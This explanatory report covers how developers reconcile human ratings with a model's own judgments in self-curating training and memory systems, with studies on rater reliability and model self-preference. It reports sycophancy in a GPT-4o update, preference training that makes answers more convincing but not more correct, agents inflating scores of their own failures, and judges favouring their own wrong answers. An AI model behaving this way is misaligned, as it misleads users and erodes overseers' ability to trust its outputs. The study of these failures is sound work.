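# Resolving disagreement between human raters and a model's own judgments in self-curating systems

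## Systems in which people and the model both score outputs

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further on outputs scored for quality, many of them the model's own. At first the scores came mostly from people, but many now come from a language model, sometimes the one that wrote the outputs. A system is self-curating when the model's own scores help determine which of its outputs are kept as training data or as entries in a memory it consults later.

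Many of these systems also collect scores from people. A human rating is a person's score of an output or choice between outputs. A model judgment is a score or choice given by a language model. The person or model giving the score is called the judge. Human and model judges often disagree. Given two answers to a question about why bread won't rise, for example, a person may prefer the short one and the model the long one. The next version of the model will write more answers of the kind preferred by whichever judge the developer follows.

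### The loop

The model receives a prompt and writes several outputs, which one or more judges score. Software then uses the scores to select outputs, usually keeping the highest-scoring one, or the highest and lowest as a contrast. The selected outputs become training data or go into a memory. The updated model, or the same model with a fuller memory, produces the next batch, so a scoring error in the first round changes which outputs are scored in the second.

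### Human preference training

The oldest common form of the loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps that developers repeat in rounds: collecting feedback from people, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

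The feedback usually consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies collect them. Raters mark their preference on a scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties, and then reduced each rating to A or B before training, discarding the strength of the preference. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. The pairs should also come from the current model or a closely related one, so each new version needs new ratings. These are expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

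A reward model is a second model that learns from these pairs to predict which outputs people will prefer. It gives every answer a number. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts even odds that a person will prefer either one. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the human labels as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. People rate a limited set of pairs, while the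 reward model scores everything the language model writes during optimisation.

### Training on AI feedback

In the second form, a language model supplies the preference labels. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In an early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised and compared answers using written principles, and its choices trained the reward model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites an early comparison which found that RLAIF and RLHF performed about equally. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of each kind of label goes into the newest commercial models.

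People still write the principles in this form, and often the prompts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels by how much continuing human input they need. Human ratings of individual items are at the lowest level. Reward models and model judges that apply human criteria are one level up, so ordinary RLHF spans two levels.

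### Self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues had one model write answers, score them and train on the results, without a separate reward model. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and gave each a score out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores varied between attempts, so the researchers averaged three scores for each answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The model then trained directly on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The first self-scored round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

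On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before self-scoring to 20.4% after two rounds. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may account for part of the gain.

The model's judging also improved, mostly because of training on worked examples of judging, which human rankings had helped to select. A model trained only on the human-written answers ordered pairs of responses as people did 65.1% of the time. Adding the worked examples raised this to 78.7%, a gain of 13.6 points. The two self-scored rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%, a further gain of 3 points.

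Later work did not find a steady rise in the judge's agreement with people. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a self-rewarding baseline for four rounds, and the baseline's judge agreed with people 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-rewarding improves a model when its self-scores match an outside judge's often enough, and degrades it when they don't. The threshold varies with the model and the task.

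### Agents that choose what to remember

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks, such as writing code or querying a database. Many agents improve by keeping a record of past attempts, without further training. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) traces this line of work from Reflexion and ExpeL in 2023 to ReasoningBank in 2025. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes each stored episode as a task, a response and a score. When a similar task arrives, the agent retrieves old episodes, uses them as examples, and stores the new attempt with a score of its own.

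Selection can look much like it does in self-rewarding training. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), an agent makes eight attempts at each task, keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts, and writes lessons from them. A model judge then screens the lessons.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how much the choice of judge matters in these systems. The researchers gave three agents a small starting memory and compared four policies: add nothing, add every attempt, add what a model judge approved, or add only what a strict check approved. On questions about medical records, accuracy was 16.9% with nothing added, 13.0% with everything added, 31.4% with the model judge and 38.9% with the strict check. On a driving task, the agent scored 37.0% with the model judge, below the 40.5% it scored with nothing added, and 50.9% with the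 strict check. On a third task, detecting network attacks, all four policies scored between 60.0% and 63.3%. The researchers call the strict check human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing outputs with known correct answers. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of accurate scores, and real people's scores would be less accurate.

Self-graded memory can help even when some of the grades are inflated. Asadolahi and colleagues found that their agent gave inflated scores to wrong episodes and went on to reuse them. On a test of writing database queries, the agent still scored 54.0%, compared with 52.4% without memory.

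### Where the two judgments meet

A person and a model can each score thousands of outputs without scoring the same one, so their conflicts are visible only on items both have judged. An output or pair on which their judgments conflict is a contested item.

People and the model can score the same output at several points in the loop. During labelling, a developer may send the same preference pair to a rater and to a model judge. Each newly rated pair also tests the reward model, whose prediction may contradict the rater's choice. When Yuan and colleagues prepared examples of judging, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked and kept an example only if the two orders agreed. After release, users give a thumbs up or thumbs down to answers that the model may have scored quite differently. Lambert notes that whether those ratings reach training depends on the application.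 With an agent, the user may report that a task failed after the agent has recorded it as a success.

In the remaining case, people deliberately check the model's labels by scoring the same outputs themselves. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person re-labelled 521 entries from citation records, 15% of the pool that a model judge had labelled. Such a check measures agreement only if the person works without seeing the model's verdict. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, raters reviewed the items on which they had disagreed with the model judge, this time seeing its label and reasons. They accepted many of the labels they had earlier contradicted. The study rightly does not count this second pass as independent agreement, since the model's reasons may have corrected the raters or merely persuaded them.

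### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of conflict is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges who pay no attention to the items will still agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use as their main measure, subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

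Chance agreement is the rate at which judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 answers and agree on 80. If each approves half of the answers, random verdicts would match on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each approves 90 and they still agree on 80, random verdicts would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. In this second case, both judges approve 80 answers, each rejects 10 that the other approves, and they never reject the same answer, so their 80% agreement is almost useless to a system that relies on them to catch bad outputs.

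Kappa can also mislead, because it sometimes falls sharply when one label dominates, even if the judges agree on nearly everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for that reason and reports the raw agreement rate with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. For the 100 verdicts in the second case above, kappa is −0.11, PABAK is 0.60, and AC1 is about 0.76, so a developer learns more from the four counts than from any single coefficient.

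### How often people and models disagree

Measured agreement between people and models varies widely with the task. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight leading models to predict which of two placements of an advertisement in a chatbot's answer people would prefer, with ties allowed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, trained a grader to compare pieces of professional work as experts would. Judges in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) marked whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule, and judges in *MKA* (2026) applied pass/fail criteria to professional tasks.

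| Study | Date | Model–human agreement | Human–human agreement | Model–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | September 2026 | 44–50% | – | – |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | October 2025 | 66% | 71% | – |
| Norman and colleagues, chat answers | June 2026 | 79–85% | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* | April 2026 | 80.4% | – | 0.67 |
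| *EUDAIMONIA* | May 2026 | 86.7% | 88.9% | 0.71 |
| *MKA* | November 2026 | 96.2% | 99.8% | – |

Disagreement thus ranges from about 4% of items to more than half. The rates are not strictly comparable, because there are more ways to disagree when choosing among three options than between two. The figures from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 model judges, need particular care because their agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. With two options and chance agreement of 50%, an agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70, so the correction for chance alone probably does not explain a kappa as low as 0.51.

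How to interpret a conflict between the model and a rater depends on how often raters agree with each other, shown in the human–human column. Experts comparing professional work contradict each other on 29% of comparisons, so a model that contradicts one expert may agree with another. In *MKA*, raters were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria, so a model judge that disagrees with one rater usually disagrees with all of them.

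An overall agreement rate can also hide large differences between kinds of entry or between criteria. In the citation check, much of the disagreement came from two kinds of entry, and excluding them raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, reports a kappa of 0.74 between a panel of models and the human consensus. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

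None of these measures shows which judge is wrong. To work that out, a developer has to check how reliable the human ratings are, and then how far to trust the model's scores of its own outputs, since model judges can show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own work higher than its quality warrants. Both checks should come before the developer looks for the cause of each conflict and chooses a rule for which judgment to use. The developer can then combine the two judgments for each item and train on the result. Over repeated rounds, as human ratings become scarce, the system may start to reward outputs that careful raters would not choose, so someone has to keep auditing it with the few ratings that remain.

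## How far the human ratings can be trusted

Human ratings, which developers often treat as the truth when they evaluate a model judge, can fail in at least four ways, and each needs its own test. Raters read less closely as they tire, so the developer compares early batches with late ones. Raters who seldom see faults start to overlook them, so the developer plants some and counts how many they miss. Raters with no settled view score the same answer differently on different days, so the developer shows them the answer again on another day. Even an alert, consistent rater can be wrong, because preference training has taught the model to write answers that people approve of. Only a check on the answer itself, such as running the code, will expose this kind of error.

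### Fatigue

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students, all native speakers, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets over ten weeks, and the software logged the time of every label. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth batch and the fifth. (This version of kappa is calculated as if a rater guessing blindly would pick each label equally often.) Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as excellent on the usual scale, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would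 have missed the decline.

Over the same period, the students gave the same label to more tweets in a row, with the average run lengthening from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the students and weaker for the third. The researchers see the longer runs as a sign that the students were on autopilot, repeating a label without thinking about each tweet.

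They may be right, but run length is a rough guide. Of the tweets that ended up with one of the three main labels, 43% were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A perfectly attentive rater who saw tweets in those proportions and in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6, only a little shorter than the late runs. A rater who came to use one label more often, for good reasons or bad, would also produce longer runs. A fairer test would be to shuffle each rater's own labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

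Speed was a poor warning sign. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. The students had also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on the tweets that split them. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

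| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of fatigue. The long gaps were mostly in the later batches, when coursework deadlines probably led the students to spread the work out, so the gaps grew longer over the same period that any tiredness would have built up. The students could not see each other's labels, but timestamps cannot show whether students who labelled a tweet in the same minute were also talking about it. Agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana, which is evidence against the explanation that the later tweets were simply harder. Because there were no known correct labels for comparison, the decline shows that the students agreed less over time,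 but not whose labels got worse.

There is much less evidence from preference rating, which produces the training data for reward models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, found that most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They propose that strain could change what raters prefer as well as how carefully they read. For example, a distressed rater might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and exposure to the same upsetting material might shift in the same direction.

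The argument is mainly mathematical. If strain affects a fraction f of the ratings and raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ in those ratings, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a preference that should be 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits these ratings exactly will score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than it should. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

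Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not remove the shift, because the raters all err in the same direction. It also adds less information than hiring the same number of independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of raters. Their calculation shows that averaging would not remove a shift shared by raters, but not that such a shift exists. To find out, they propose an audit in which a developer checks whether preferences drift with time on task, or after a rater has seen many distressing prompts. If the proportions stay steady after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible. Its most direct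 prediction is that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content, which can be tested only with rater-level records that companies keep private.

### Rare faults

Sometimes a person and a model disagree because the person has missed a fault in an answer. The risk is higher when faults are rare. For instance, a rater checking a strong model's answers for invented citations may read dozens of clean answers in a row.

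Psychologists have studied the problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a luggage scan. In the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect also affects professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

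A searcher could miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while the ability to tell targets apart did not reliably change. The size of the rise is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of selective publication, and because more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for inclusion.

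Lapses of attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, rarity and fatigue are harder to separate than the research on each suggests.

The pooled experiments used medical images, luggage, objects, shapes and letters, so they do not show how large the effect would be for someone reading a chatbot's answers. The size probably depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because repeated confirmation that nothing was there kept reminding them how rare targets were. Raters of text often get no such feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback,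 the effect can reverse, and they start putting milder cases into the category that has become rare. Levari and colleagues described this reversal in 2018 for both coloured dots and written research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

A rater looking for rare faults in text might therefore miss them or start seeing faults that aren't there, depending partly on the feedback the rater gets. This is even less certain for preference pairs, because the rater has to choose one of the answers and cannot report that nothing is wrong.

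A developer can find out whether its raters approve too many items or too few by planting known faults among ordinary items, at a low rate for some raters and a high rate for others, and counting misses and false alarms separately. Overall accuracy would hide this bias, because if 1% of answers have a fault, a rater who approves everything is 99% accurate.

### Preferences that change from one day to the next

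Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people asked which answer they prefer often have no preference to report. They start from decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then gave almost unrelated answers when asked again months later. They also found similar behaviour in two public datasets of human ratings.

In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these cases. Nobody has reason to feel strongly about a routine greeting, so the three scores carry no information about the rater's values. The reply about West can seem balanced or evasive,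 and its score probably depends on which impression was stronger at the time. Such a score carries some information, though less than a settled opinion would.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the person having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to slips such as careless reading, and 1 to a real opinion that was still forming. These counts do not show how common instability is, because the researchers selected cases in which the scores disagreed.

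The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how consistent raters are. It has 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. For three pairs of requests that one of the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

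The paper's best-known result is that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix suggests a lower figure. In it, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and repeatedly drew panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts and the less consistent half on 11. If the dataset has 150 prompts, 17 flips is about 11%, while the two counts added together are about 18.7%, close to the published figure.

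Their measure of inconsistency also differs from a repeat test. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the person's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 therefore looks more consistent than one who gives a trivial privacy question 20 and a serious one 90, even though the second rater may be paying more attention to how serious each question is.

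The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer who dropped the other half would get a stricter system. The data do not show that stricter verdicts are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot easily avoid the problem when hiring raters.

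The direct test of raters' consistency is to show them the same item again after a delay, sometimes reworded or with the two answers swapped. Even this will not detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

### Answers optimised to please

Even a careful rater with stable preferences can choose the worse answer if it is more persuasive. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views (reviewed in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). Training on those preferences encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

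Wen and colleagues measured a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. Preference training made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems. Those models were far weaker than today's, and the raters were short of time, so the figures are not estimates for current systems. They do show that ordinary preference training can make human ratings less accurate even if the raters have not changed.

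In later theoretical work, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe, Shapira and colleagues specify when training increases sycophancy. If the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief tend to receive a higher learned reward than those that don't, training will make endorsement more common. A developer can check for this before training by scoring both kinds of answer with the reward model.

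The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

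Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

Both sides of this conflict were human. Thousands of quick ratings recorded whether users liked an answer when they read it, while a few testers judged how the model behaved more generally. OpenAI could not have decided which people to believe by applying a rule that human ratings outrank model judgments. Nor is a large number of quick ratings enough to outweigh a small number of careful ones, since extra thumbs-up ratings only measure the same immediate reaction more precisely. OpenAI did not say how much of the problem came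 from the thumbs ratings alone.

To detect this kind of error, a developer needs items whose quality can be checked independently of the ratings. If approval rises from one version of the model to the next while the share of correct answers stays flat, the model is probably getting better at pleasing raters. For answers that no test can check, a developer can give a few raters more time and access to sources, and see whether their choices differ from those made quickly.

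### Session limits and repeated items

There is little evidence of how much limiting working time helps with rater fatigue. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label it together online. They also suggest a break or a discussion when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. They did not test these recommendations, and 1.8 is not far above the 1.6 that an attentive rater would have produced on their tweets. Rating together might also raise agreement only because raters influence one another. Slowing raters down is not a reliable substitute. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing searchers to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

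Repeated items are cheap and need no expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much they reveal. In their model, a rater considers a fraction η of preference pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful rater sometimes changes answer, with probability δ/2. The chance that the rater gives the same answer twice is then:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

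A rater who is careful 80% of the time, with δ at 0.1, will repeat the same choice on 86% of pairs. If δ is known, the developer could use 100 repeated pairs to estimate that 80% figure to within about 15 percentage points. That is enough to identify someone who is mostly guessing, but not to distinguish a good rater from a very good one.

The alternative is to have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets this would take roughly 100 to 500 items per rater, even under generous assumptions. Many of the pairs were so close that careful people disagree on them, which made careful and careless raters hard to tell apart. Repeating items avoids this problem because each rater is compared only with themselves, but it assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be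 perfectly consistent and pass the test without reading either answer.

### Questions with known answers, and pay tied to them

Known-answer questions can catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, if the shorter one is sometimes correct. The developer mixes items with an established answer into the ordinary work and scores the rater on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds on 90 online raters: ordinary-looking preference pairs with a clear winner, and questions containing an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. For each kind, they compared how accurately raters who got every check right and raters who got at least one wrong answered the remaining items. The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones better, probably because raters can easily spot and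 obey an instruction without reading anything else carefully.

Liu, Cai and colleagues selected the pairs that a reward model was most certain about. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. This method is risky in a system meant to settle conflicts between people and models, because if the reward model is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, the checks will penalise the raters who notice. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the candidate pairs, which would reduce that risk.

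A developer can also pay raters a bonus for passing checks with known answers. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) did this in *Real-World Summarization*, where they hired 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions written by a language model. They recruited native English speakers with good records, ran three pilot studies, and raised pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour for anyone who passed two checks. In one, the description of a Dubai hotel mentioned views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks. When the company's experts reviewed 60 of the errors that workers had marked, they found that 32 were not errors. Two of the three language models tested as judges passed the Hudson River check, but all three were unreliable on subtler errors.

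Every worker was offered the same bonus, so the study cannot show whether the money helped. Ratings on this task were unreliable even with a bonus of more than half the base rate. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks with long texts and partly subjective judgments.

Extra checks remove luck from bonuses more slowly than they would if raters' effort were fixed. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a rater who is almost sure to pass has a reason to ease off until the result is in doubt again. In their model, the variance in who gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, so going from 25 checks to 100 would cut it by a little more than half. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that pay which rises steadily with the score works better in theory than a single pass mark. Neither theory has a matching experiment that measures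 how much a bonus improves preference ratings.

There is some evidence that rewards help people find rare targets in visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. How often a target appeared still affected performance more than the reward did.

### Making faults less rare, and using several raters

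Known-answer items can also change how rare a fault seems to the rater. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried something similar on a commercial labelling platform, where 290 people competed for small prizes by sorting images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. A third of the images had known answers, on which people received feedback, and the rest were the actual work. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the actual work, but their share of the known-answer images was 20% for some people and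 50% for others. The higher share reduced misses and increased false alarms, leaving the two kinds of error much more evenly balanced. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each does. A developer screening for dangerous medical advice may accept many false alarms, but one selecting training examples may not want to throw away that many good answers.

Adding raters is the most common remedy, and it works well when their errors are independent. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time. But adding raters makes the result worse when most of them tend to make the same mistake. If each has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, a majority of seven will notice it only 29% of the time. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in earlier data from students sorting the same kind of images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students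 missed 51% of them, and majorities of seven missed more. When the share of cancerous cells was less extreme, majorities generally did better than individuals.

A second reader can still help if one report is enough to trigger a closer look, because a fault then gets through only when both readers miss it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases to the stream of scans did not improve detection over having two people screen each scan.

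Epping and colleagues got better results by asking for probabilities. Some of their raters gave each cell a percentage chance of being cancerous, and the researchers averaged nine of these estimates per image. They first adjusted each person's estimates using the known-answer images, which on its own made misses more common. The averages were too low. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, about three quarters were actually cancerous. The researchers then adjusted the averages in the same way:

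ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the average estimate, q is the corrected probability, and the researchers chose α and β to fit the known-answer images. A positive β raises every estimate, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them. When cancerous cells made up 20% of both the known-answer images and the actual work, this second correction lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Majority votes on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. An image classifier trained on those votes missed 24% in images it had not seen, so most of the raters' bias passed into the model.

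## How far the model's scores of its own outputs can be trusted

A language model may score its own answer highly because the answer is good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus's answers best overall. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower. Opus would look heavily biased and Qwen fair if we considered only how often each model preferred its own answers.

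To detect self-preference, a developer needs a standard for what the output should have scored. The standard can be a reference answer (the best available truth, such as a test result or an expert's verdict) or other judges' scores of the same output. The estimate of self-preference depends heavily on which standard the developer uses.

### Earned and unearned wins

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, consider a judge that compares its own answer with another model's. They define bias as the rate at which the judge votes for itself minus the rate at which its answer really is better, and split it into two parts:

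bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is better.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge votes for itself in 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Its wrong votes for itself make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of all comparisons, and its wrong votes against itself make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.10, because the judge votes for itself 70% of the time when it should do so 60% of the time.

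The two kinds of error can offset each other in the measure of bias. If the same judge recognised only 73% of its better answers, its bias would be almost zero, but it would still award itself just as many unearned wins. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

An ILSP of 40% means that the judge picks its own answer in 40% of the comparisons where that answer is worse, but self-preference may not explain all of those choices. The judge's answer tends to be worse on questions it finds difficult, and a model that cannot answer a question may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. To separate this difficulty from self-preference, the researchers kept the question and the opposing answer the same, but replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If the judge in the example picks the replacement 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 percentage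 points are self-preference. Since the judge's own answer is worse in 40% of all comparisons, those 5 points amount to 2 extra wins in every 100 comparisons.

### What remains after the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty about difficult questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. Judges were about as uncertain about other models' inferior answers as about their own, with a correlation of 0.85.

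Judges varied widely around the averages. On a set of maths problems, the measured effect fell by 98.8% on average, but that average includes reductions of more than 100% for judges that chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own. These judges offset others that still favoured themselves. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points after the control, although it had only 20 wrong answers to test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, including Llama 3.3 70B, which did so by 23 points. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about 20 points less often than other models' inferior ones.

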